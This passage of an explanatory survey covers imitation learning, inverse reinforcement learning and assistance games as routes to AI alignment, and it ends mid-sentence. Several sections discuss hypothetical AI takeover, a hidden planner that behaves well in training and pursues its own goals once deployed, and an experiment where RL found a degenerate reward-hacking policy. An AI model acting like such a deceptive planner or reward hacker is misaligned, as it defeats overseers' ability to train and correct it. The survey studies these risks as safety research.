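Copying has a mathematical guarantee that doesn't require anyone to know the reward function. Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied when errors grow with the length of a task. Rohatgi and colleagues restate their result for a system that chooses from a finite set Π of policies, one of which is the person's true policy. With n recordings and probability at least 1 − δ,

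D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π| / δ) / n

where D, the Hellinger distance, measures how far the copy's complete sequences of actions differ from the person's. On any quality score from 0 to 1, the copy's average is at most D below the person's. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 1%, D is about 0.06. The bound doesn't get worse for longer sequences, and it holds for scores that nobody has thought of writing down.

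The guarantee fails if the true policy isn't in the set, which is normal for a model of everything people write. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that D² can then grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, even when the set contains a policy that would have stayed close to the true one. Even where the guarantee holds, an error of 0.06 is small for the chance of burnt onions but enormous for the chance of a disaster that should happen less than once in a billion dinners.

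### Why a good copy might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI system that imitates people probably won't take total control of humanity and let everyone die. No human has ever gained such control, and very few humans who did would let everyone die. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people better than that. More generally, a good enough copy does dangerous things about as rarely as the people it copies.

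The premise about people is historically true, but nobody has ever had the power to rule everyone else, so the recordings can't show what a person would do with it. A single copy of human behaviour running at human speed would have human abilities, so it wouldn't have that power either. But a million fast copies working together would be in a situation that no human has been in.

The number of copies matters for smaller disasters too. If a person does something disastrous on one working day in ten million, a company that runs ten million copies of that person can expect one disaster a day. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is only about extinction, and people commit fraud and start wars often enough for a faithful copy to learn how.

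The premise that the copy will be good is harder to test, because the copy must avoid rare, terrible actions even in situations the recordings don't cover. An average score over ordinary situations is weak evidence that it will.

### Planners inside the copy

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers a different worry, that a system trained to copy people might develop an internal planner with its own goals. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) explains the worry briefly. People plan, so a system that copies them well will probably learn some planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the system learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner could have reasons to seek power that the person never had. Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered.

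Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings rule out such a planner. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from an agent that would take over the world to make sure the paper was perfect. A copy could still behave like a human in most situations and like an unlimited planner in a few, but that is a more complicated explanation of the recordings than "a human did all of this", and training should favour the simpler one. This seems right for a near-perfect imitator, but Krueger had already objected, in the discussion under the original post, that near-perfect imitation was unrealistic for systems built in the coming decades.

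A planner might also hide its goals. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described a system that behaves well during training so that training doesn't change its goals, then pursues them once it is deployed. In an imitator, one part of the network would work out what a human would do, and the planner would decide whether to pass the answer on. Cohen and Hutter note that the planner would have to pass it on every time during training. They argue that since the planner does nothing to improve the copying, each adjustment to the network should gradually remove it. They don't consider this argument conclusive, and they say it gets more complicated if the planner and the copying part share parameters. They also doubt that a planner would come to believe that the world continues after its current calculation, since nothing it did in training would have depended on whether it does. Both replies are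 based on reasoning about what training favours, and the paper includes no experiments.

### Copies that ask when they are unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that hands control back to the person when it is unsure what the person would do. In the kitchen, it would work like this:

1. The robot keeps a list of candidate policies for the cook, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the cook acts.
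2. It ranks the candidates and keeps the plausible ones. A candidate counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to ask the cook to take over.

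Suppose two candidates are plausible. When the onions brown, one stirs 70% of the time and waits 30%, and the other stirs 60% and waits 40%. The robot stirs 60% of the time, waits 30%, and asks 10%. When a pan catches fire, one candidate covers it with a lid 95% of the time and throws water on it 5%, and the other does the reverse. The robot now does each 5% of the time and asks 90%. If the candidate that favours the lid is correct, the robot is no more likely to throw water without asking than the cook is, and if the cook would never throw water, neither will the robot.

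This works as long as the true policy stays among the plausible candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of it always staying there is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the robot's initial probability for the true policy. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that is 99%. The true policy's presence also restrains a hidden planner, meaning a candidate that imitates the cook perfectly until it sees a chance to seize power. The true policy gives seizing power a probability of zero, and the robot uses the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives. Cohen made this point in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about the work, but warned that getting rid of such planners in practice might not be easy.

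They also prove a limit on asking. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite even over an infinite lifetime, the robot must ask less and less often, but it may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the robot would still ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps and 2,000 times in its first million. With two actions and the values of w and α above, the right-hand side is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, so in the worst case the robot could ask at every step throughout any realistic period of use without violating the theorem.

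Simulation results are more encouraging. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. A client needed a recommendation at roughly 12,300 of those steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. No client quit. But the simulation was set up so that the true policy was among the candidates, and they acknowledge that any computational model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. They also offer no general way to choose α, which depends on an unknown w.

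A further theorem covers events that are rare for the person. The rarer an event would be with the person in charge, the lower the limit on its probability with the imitator in charge, but the limit falls only with the logarithm of the person's probability. For 1,000 steps and the numbers above, the limit is below 100% only if the cook's chance of causing the event is less than about one in 10 to the power of seven million. In practice, the protection is therefore strongest against things the cook would never do.

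This design also gives up the clean break between watching and acting. The cook has to stay within reach, perhaps indefinitely.

### Human faults and human limits

A copy inherits the cook's faults. If the cook makes the worse sauce on 27% of evenings, a perfect copy will too. The designers could have the robot always take the cook's most common action, which would give the better sauce every time. But this would make the results worse wherever the cook is usually wrong, and the safety argument would apply less well because the robot would no longer be a faithful copy.

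Copying behaviour also limits how skilled a system can become. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argued that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. They expected other training methods to outperform imitation in the long run, though imitation might produce research assistants that help make those methods safe. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, proposed a way to partly overcome this limit. A model that predicts people could predict what they would write under conditions that haven't occurred, and could predict people more capable than any in its data, but it still couldn't exceed what some conceivable human could do.

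Cohen and Hutter had earlier looked for something better than imitation. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), they described a cautious agent that pursues rewards and asks a human mentor for help less and less often. They proved that it eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor. Apart from a toy example, they argued only informally that it would do much better than some mentors.

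In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that the ceiling applies to language models. He points out that the internet probably contains lists of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the list has to factor each product, which is much harder. Training therefore rewards abilities that no writer had, although this doesn't prove that a model will acquire them.

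If Yudkowsky is right, some of Cohen and Hutter's replies are weaker. One responds to the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that a model might continue a story about a superintelligent AI by acting out the takeover. They say a human author can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so a copy of the author can't either. That is true of the text an accurate copy produces, however sophisticated the computation behind it, but it is less reassuring if the copy is inaccurate and more capable than the author.

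### After the copying stage

Developers pretrain their leading models to copy people, then use reinforcement learning to make them earn more reward. They often add a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence the new model's actions give, on average, that they didn't come from the pretrained one. If the pretrained model copies people well, the penalty might seem to keep the new model human-like.

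*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. For every hypothesis about the cook, an ideal copier must also give some probability to a twin that behaves identically until the first power cut and then does whatever earns the most reward. No recording from before the power cut can distinguish the two. If the twin takes 20 extra bits to describe, it is about a millionth as probable as the original hypothesis. Sampling from the copy would almost never produce the twin's behaviour, but reinforcement learning searches for high reward and can find it. Switching to that behaviour adds at most about 20 bits to the total KL penalty, however long the robot then runs. More recordings help only when they include simple events that hadn't happened before, because those events can then no longer trigger a switch, and the paper proves that this removes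 possible triggers extremely slowly.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student replied in a positive tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and, 89% of the time, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat teacher. It preferred the original to the 10-nat teacher, which fell silent less reliably, 85% of the time.

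Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves this way, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from people than from the model that imitated them. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test their claim that the highest-reward policies are usually simple. They propose measuring the penalty against the imitator that asks when it is unsure. In theory this is at least as strict as measuring it against the real person, but they knew of no practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

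The safety argument therefore applies best to a pretrained model with no further training. Cohen and Hutter make a similar distinction, contrasting the small risk they see in imitators with the risk from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. They want regulators to restrict the spread of such agents.

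## The case that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants

Suppose the robot has watched the cook for so long that it can predict the cook's every move in any situation. It now knows enough to copy the cook. To pursue the cook's goals, though, it still has to work out what they are, and many different goals could lead to the same moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, distinguish three sources of this ambiguity:

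- The scale of the rewards is arbitrary. This does no harm, because it doesn't affect which dinner the cook prefers.
- The robot has seen the cook in only one kitchen. Watching the cook in enough different kitchens can fix this.
- The robot doesn't know how good the cook is at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of watching can fix this.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

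Even if the cook never makes a mistake, many reward functions fit what the robot sees. One gives 0 for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. Another gives 1 for whatever the cook does in each situation and 0 for anything else.

If the cook is Boltzmann-rational and the robot knows β, the zero reward drops out, because it predicts that the cook will stir the onions and leave them equally often. But a large family of reward functions remains. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, and researchers call it potential shaping. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one picks any number Φ(s) for each situation and changes the reward to

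R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward here may also depend on the next situation, s′. The change adds γΦ(s′) when the person enters s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when they leave it one step later. Discounting multiplies the subtracted amount by γ, so the two cancel exactly. The only remaining term is −Φ for the situation the person started in, which they can't change.

Take the earlier kitchen with only soft and burnt onions, and let γ = 0.9, Φ(soft) = 0 and Φ(burnt) = 10.

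| What happens | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| The onions are soft and the cook stirs | 1 | 1 |
| The onions are soft and the cook leaves them | 0 | 9 |
| The onions are burnt and the cook stirs | 1 | −9 |
| The onions are burnt and the cook leaves them | 0 | −1 |

The reshaped rewards give the cook 9 points for burning the onions but take away 9 for getting soft ones back, so they don't mean that the cook loves burning onions. Once future rewards are included, stirring is worth exactly 1 more than leaving the onions, in both situations and under both reward functions. The cook is therefore equally likely to stir under either function, and the robot can't tell which one is real.

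Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves. Their person follows the economists' version of the Boltzmann formula, with rewards that depend on the situation and the action. With n situations and k actions, the robot has n × k rewards to find. Watching gives it the probability of each action, but the probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so that is only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. One number per situation stays unknown. In the onion kitchen, the robot needs four rewards, and a perfect record of how often the cook stirs supplies two numbers. (One of the two missing numbers is the harmless constant that anyone can add to every reward.)

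Economists had already reached this result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that choice probabilities in the economists' model leave essentially only potential shaping undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further gap, since rewards can take any value in situations the person never enters, such as a kitchen fire.

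None of this matters if the robot acts only where it learned. Skalse and Abate prove that if the cook really is Boltzmann-rational, and the robot acts in the same kitchen with the same γ, then every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function. A perfect cook reveals less, because the robot can learn the best policy but usually not how the others rank. For example, a cook who always serves soft onions on time never shows whether burnt onions are worse than late ones.

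### Taking the reward somewhere else

The main argument for inferring rewards was that they carry over to new circumstances. Suppose the robot has settled on the reshaped rewards, and its designers then reduce the weight on future rewards by setting γ to 0.5. Burning soft onions now gives a reward of 9, and leaving them burnt gives −1 at every later step, which adds up to −1 after discounting, for a total of 8. Stirring forever is worth only 2, so the robot burns the onions, whereas with the original rewards it would have kept stirring.

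Skalse and Abate prove that no change in γ is safe if the person's actions affect what happens next. They prove the same for any change, however small, in how the world responds to actions. Suppose a cream sauce curdles half the time. One reward function gives 1 for making it, whatever happens. Another gives 1,001 if it curdles and −999 if it doesn't. Both average 1, so they predict the same behaviour. On a new stove where the sauce curdles 51% of the time, the first still averages 1, but the second averages 21. Bigger numbers can make this gap as large as one likes. On Skalse and Abate's scale for comparing reward functions, two that fit the original behaviour equally well can be as far apart on the new stove as the scale allows.

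The theorem shows only that such reward functions exist, not that a learning program would choose one. Designers can also rule them out, for instance by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on whether the sauce curdles. But then the robot relies on the designers' knowledge of cooks, since the cook's behaviour is equally consistent with a reward that does depend on it.

### Watching in more than one environment

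Observing the person in a second environment can remove much of this ambiguity. If the cook is in a hurry one week, so that their γ drops to 0.5, and they still mostly stir, the robot can discard the reshaped rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in how the world responds to actions or in how much the person discounts the future.

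*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a program can run to check whether two environments differ sufficiently to determine the reward. The test combines the environments' transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent columns. With n situations, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 situations each, the rank was always the required 35. In a grid world of 100 squares, watching two experts was enough when one moved in a random direction 40% of the time and the other 20%.

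Real environments often fail this test. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the situation changes entirely on its own, as the weather does, behaviour cannot determine the reward, however many environments it is observed in. Two cooks who differ only in whether they like rain will make the same dinners, because neither can affect the rain.

This is often harmless, because the robot usually can't do anything about rain either. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid world with a wind that pushed the agent around. After they observed experts under four different wind patterns, observing more experts added no information. The reward was still ambiguous, but every reward function that fit the observations produced the best behaviour under any other wind pattern. The ambiguity would matter if a machine could control something that the people it watched could not.

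They also studied a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. The model failed the general test, with a rank of 552 where 799 was needed. Once they assumed that the company's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the behaviour determined the weights exactly. Assumptions about what can matter to someone can therefore substitute for more observation.

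All these results generously assume that the robot knows how the world works, how much the person discounts the future and how reliably they choose, and that it has unlimited recordings. Cao and colleagues warn that with limited recordings, small errors can turn into large ones if the two environments are nearly alike.

It also matters which environments the robot sees. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A learner taught only in world 1 recovers a reward that works in both, but one taught only in world 2 can end up with a reward that fails in world 1, even with unlimited teaching. A household robot can't choose its environments. If the stove breaks in week two and the cook buys a different one, the robot sees a second environment, but if nothing changes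 during the month, it may never see one.

### Choosing the environments

A robot that could choose the kitchen would learn faster. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner has a fixed list of environments and asks an expert to demonstrate in one at a time. It first goes through the list in order until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

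After the first phase, the value lost in the worst environment on the list provably shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. An environment that isn't on the list can have an additional loss that never shrinks, because parts of the reward that matter there can't be learned from any of the listed environments.

In tests on sets of 100 mazes with 49 squares each, where the expert wanted to reach one of three goals, a version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block off every goal and the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders at random, and the learner can conclude that the other squares are all worth the same.

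In another test, the learners had ten randomly generated environments of uneven variety and 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then measured the value each method lost in the worst of 1,000 new environments:

| Method | Value lost (× 100) |
|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments without the first phase | 12.6 |
| IRL, choosing environments after the first phase | 13.6 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | 19.6 |
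| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 20.0 |
| IRL in one environment | 24.4 |

In the last two rows, when all the demonstrations came from one environment, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward and then applying that reward elsewhere worked worse than copying the expert. The ranking was the same when the ten environments were evenly varied. IRL needed several environments before it overtook copying, which is a problem for a robot that has spent a month in one kitchen.

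The experts in these tests were simulated, and the learner knew how reliably they chose. Villin and colleagues also prove that an expert who is worse than the learner assumes adds error in proportion to the shortfall. A robot that changes the kitchen to see what the cook will do is also no longer just watching.

### Difficult decisions reveal more

Some informative decisions arise without any intervention. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) compares two decisions about quarantine. If a traveller tests negative on a perfectly accurate test, nobody would quarantine them, so the decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs public health against personal freedom. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh health and freedom differently will decide differently.

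Laidlaw and Russell study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor treats a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor with c = 0.1 considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and treats anyone with a risk of 10% or more. To find c, the observer looks for the lowest risk at which the doctor treats.

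The number of decisions that is enough to find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p ε)

where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 738. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

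The method also works when the doctor makes some kinds of systematic mistakes. Suppose the doctor looks only at the blood pressure and heart rate in each patient's file. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies, with each patient's risk adjusted for what the doctor takes into account. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, it can still find c under some further conditions, but the number of decisions it needs to see grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

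The observer still has to know the true risks and have a list of the mistakes the doctor might make. A doctor with c = 0.1 who believes that every risk is twice as high as it is will start treating at a true risk of 5%. An observer who hasn't thought of that mistake will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the real figure is nine.

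### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer has no such list. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits, biases and mistakes. Applying p to R gives the policy the robot observes, π = p(R). The robot knows π and has to work out both p and R.

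Behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. Given any reward function R and any policy π, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R fits the behaviour.

That planner describes a cook who would stir the onions no matter what they wanted, which isn't a believable account of anyone. But planners that do respond to rewards have the same problem. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest. Suppose the cook always stirs:

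| Planner | Reward for stirring | Reward for leaving | What the cook does | What a robot pursuing this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Stirs | Stirs |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Stirs | Lets the onions burn |
| Stirs whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Stirs | Anything |

The same reversal works for any planner p, however realistic. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. Then −p with −R produces the same actions as p with R. So every sensible account of the cook has an opposite in which the cook wants the reverse of everything and consistently acts against those wants. Both accounts predict the same actions in every kitchen, so watching the cook in new environments doesn't help to tell them apart.

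Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. The problem affects any robot meant to do better than the cook, because the robot needs to know which of the cook's actions were mistakes. A robot that only copies the cook avoids the problem because copying requires only π.

A cautious policy doesn't avoid the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more. Suppose the cook's favourite dinner is worth 1 and the dinner they hate is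 worth −1. A robot that makes soft onions has a regret of 0 if the cook likes them and 2 if the cook hates them. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

The opposite cook seems far-fetched, so one might expect a robot that favours simple explanations to reject it. Favouring simplicity solves similar problems elsewhere in machine learning. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but programs that favour simple curves usually predict the next point well.

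Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the opposite cook is about as simple as the sensible one, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. Any small difference in length could favour either, depending on the programming language. The robot's starting odds between the two never change, because both accounts make the same predictions.

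The accounts in the table do even better, because their programs are close to the shortest possible. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, so no program for the pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each account in the table needs only the policy and a line or two of extra code.

An accurate account of what a person wants is probably more complex than the simplest explanation of their behaviour, because it has to include the size of every bias. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that irrelevant information, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. To work out what a box of chocolates was worth to someone, we would need to know how much of their offer was due to the digits, and a record of the offers doesn't show that. If this is right, a robot that favours simple explanations will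 favour wrong ones.

This last step is a conjecture. The shortest description of the cook's behaviour might refer to the cook's real goals, much as the shortest description of the planets' movements refers to gravity. Even then, the accurate account would only be as simple as the ones in the table, so simplicity would give the robot no reason to choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann also concede that the accurate account is the shortest in some programming languages, since one could design a language that abbreviates it to a single character. But designing that language would require already knowing what the person wants.

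### Building in what people already assume

People work out each other's goals all the time. A guest who hears the cook swear at a smoking pan knows that the cook didn't want burnt onions. If behaviour is so ambiguous, we need to explain how people do this.

Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions. One might be that swearing usually follows a mistake. They hope that engineers could build a small number of such assumptions into a robot and that it could learn the rest from data, but they don't show how many it would need.

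Boltzmann rationality is already an assumption of this kind. It excludes the opposite cook by declaring that better actions are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong, because a person who makes the same mistake every time will look like someone who wants the result. (How much harm a slightly wrong assumption does is a separate question.)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, which doesn't require a formula for how people choose. The designers state how far, at most, each demonstrator's results could fall short of the best possible. The program then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Any reasonable limit rules out the opposite cook, because someone who always gets the worst result falls short by the maximum.

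Each new demonstrator can shrink but never enlarge the set of remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would have left, even if no demonstrator is near-perfect, provided that their different shortcomings rule out enough of the alternatives. They also construct cases where their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small while maximum entropy IRL and a ranking method keep a large error.

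However, the designers have to set the limits. If any one is too tight, the program will discard the true reward function, and if they are too loose, it will keep many wrong ones. It will also keep a reward function that is the same everywhere, because all behaviour is optimal under it, so the designers need another rule to exclude it.

Anyone who makes this reply therefore gives up the claim that behaviour is enough, and faces the problem of whose assumptions to build in. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison by Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who in 1974 asked people about a well-known pair of choices between gambles. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Two designers could watch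 the same cook, build in the assumptions that seem obvious to each of them, and end up with robots that pursue different goals.

### Adding what people say

The robot could also listen to the cook. If the cook says "I hate burnt onions", that seems to settle the matter.

Speaking is formally another action, though, so the opposite account covers it too. On that account, the cook loves burnt onions and reliably says the reverse of what would get them. Nobody believes this, but the robot can reject it only if its designers assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is quite mild, and it lets the robot use an enormous amount of evidence.

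The discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning human goals well enough to outperform people at pursuing them, shows what the assumption can involve. A commenter proposed that the machine first learn how people want their lives to go while they are still working out their values, perhaps with time to think and protection from manipulation. It would then learn their full values only from lives of that kind. The post's author replied that this amounts to assuming that people may be wrong in anything they do, except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. The author thought this better than most such assumptions, but said it could still be false. The commenter agreed, and expected to be wrong about how their own life should go.

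What people say about their wants can also be unreliable. Laidlaw and Russell note that people can find it hard to judge options described in the abstract, so their answers may differ from what they would choose in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values change with the order of the questions. Someone who adds speech to the evidence therefore concedes that watching wasn't enough, and that the robot needs a model of how people misreport what they want as well as one of how they act badly in pursuing it.

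### Inferring some values from others

Watching people also doesn't reveal preferences they have never had the chance to act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never faced that situation, yet anyone can guess that even a stranger has this preference, because people care about their health and a scorpion threatens it.

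The proposal is that machines should reason in the same way. Many things matter to people only because of what they lead to, so the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much the person believes o changes the expected value from another outcome x. Suppose Miriam values flu at −100 and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk of catching it from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

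A machine can also reason backwards from Miriam's vaccination to her desire to avoid flu, and then infer what she would think of other ways of avoiding it. According to de Font-Reaulx, a machine using standard IRL could miss this and conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A machine that made this mistake would keep offering her injections after flu had disappeared. IRL can avoid the mistake because it separates the reward for an action from the value of its consequences, but only if its designers included flu in the model.

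This reply is useful because it lets a machine infer what people want in situations that nobody has been in, including disasters. But inferring from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to avoid flu requires assuming that she acts to get what she wants, and the reply doesn't supply that assumption. Her vaccination is also consistent with her wanting flu and being bad at getting what she wants. A person's beliefs matter as well. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. To tell which, a machine needs prior information about Ben, such as that he hates anchovies.

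Mistaken beliefs also raise a question that knowing more about the person wouldn't answer. Suppose someone wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. Even if a machine knew exactly what they wanted and believed, its designers would still have to decide whether it should help them smoke.

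## The case for learning and acting at the same time

If the robot is still unsure what the cook wants after a month of silent watching, one remedy is for them to cook together. The robot can then ask questions and try things, and the cook can correct it or make an extra effort to show it what they want.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the best-known case for learning and acting at the same time. It responded to a simple plan to watch people, infer their reward function, and have a machine pursue it. According to a retrospective essay, *Post mortem ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, people thinking about AI alignment had considered a huge version of this plan, which would have run inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a database of human behaviour such as the internet, then trained an AI system to maximise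 the resulting reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in the plan. One is that a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee could end up trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal that the person gets what the person wants.

The other flaw is that standard IRL assumes people do their tasks efficiently while the robot silently watches. This excludes teaching, questions and practice, so it is a poor way for a robot to learn to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and demonstrate what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. A good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, and would try making a cup under guidance, even if the first few were bad.

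### The assistance game

Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, extends the Markov decision process (MDP) to two players who act in the same surroundings. Both players can see the situation, and the discount factor works as before. The other parts are:

- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the person and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of the next situation, given what both of them do.
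- Θ, the set of things the person might want. The person knows which one, θ, is true, and the robot doesn't.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀, the starting probabilities of each situation and each θ, which both players know.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair earns the highest expected total reward. Designers don't have to reward the person for teaching or the robot for asking, because the best pair includes both whenever they raise the shared total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some best pair depends only on the current situation and the robot's current probabilities for θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at those probabilities.

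Watching first and acting later is a special case. The person and the robot take turns in the learning phase, and the robot acts alone in the deployment phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the deployment phase the robot does best by maximising the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore acts exactly as if it were certain of that average, even when the possible goals are very different, because it will learn nothing more about θ and has no reason to wait.

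### Paperclips and staples

An example about office supplies shows why expert behaviour can be a poor way to teach a robot what a person wants. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts out treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

An ordinary expert maximises the value of their own two items. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

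Now suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples.

| | Person makes two staples | Person makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the person's items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| What the robot makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the robot's items | 45.9 | 50 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51 |

By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The robot ends up with a slightly wrong estimate of θ but makes the right things.

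To find every θ for which this pays, compare the totals. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ). One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, whatever θ is. Making one of each is therefore at least as good as making staples if

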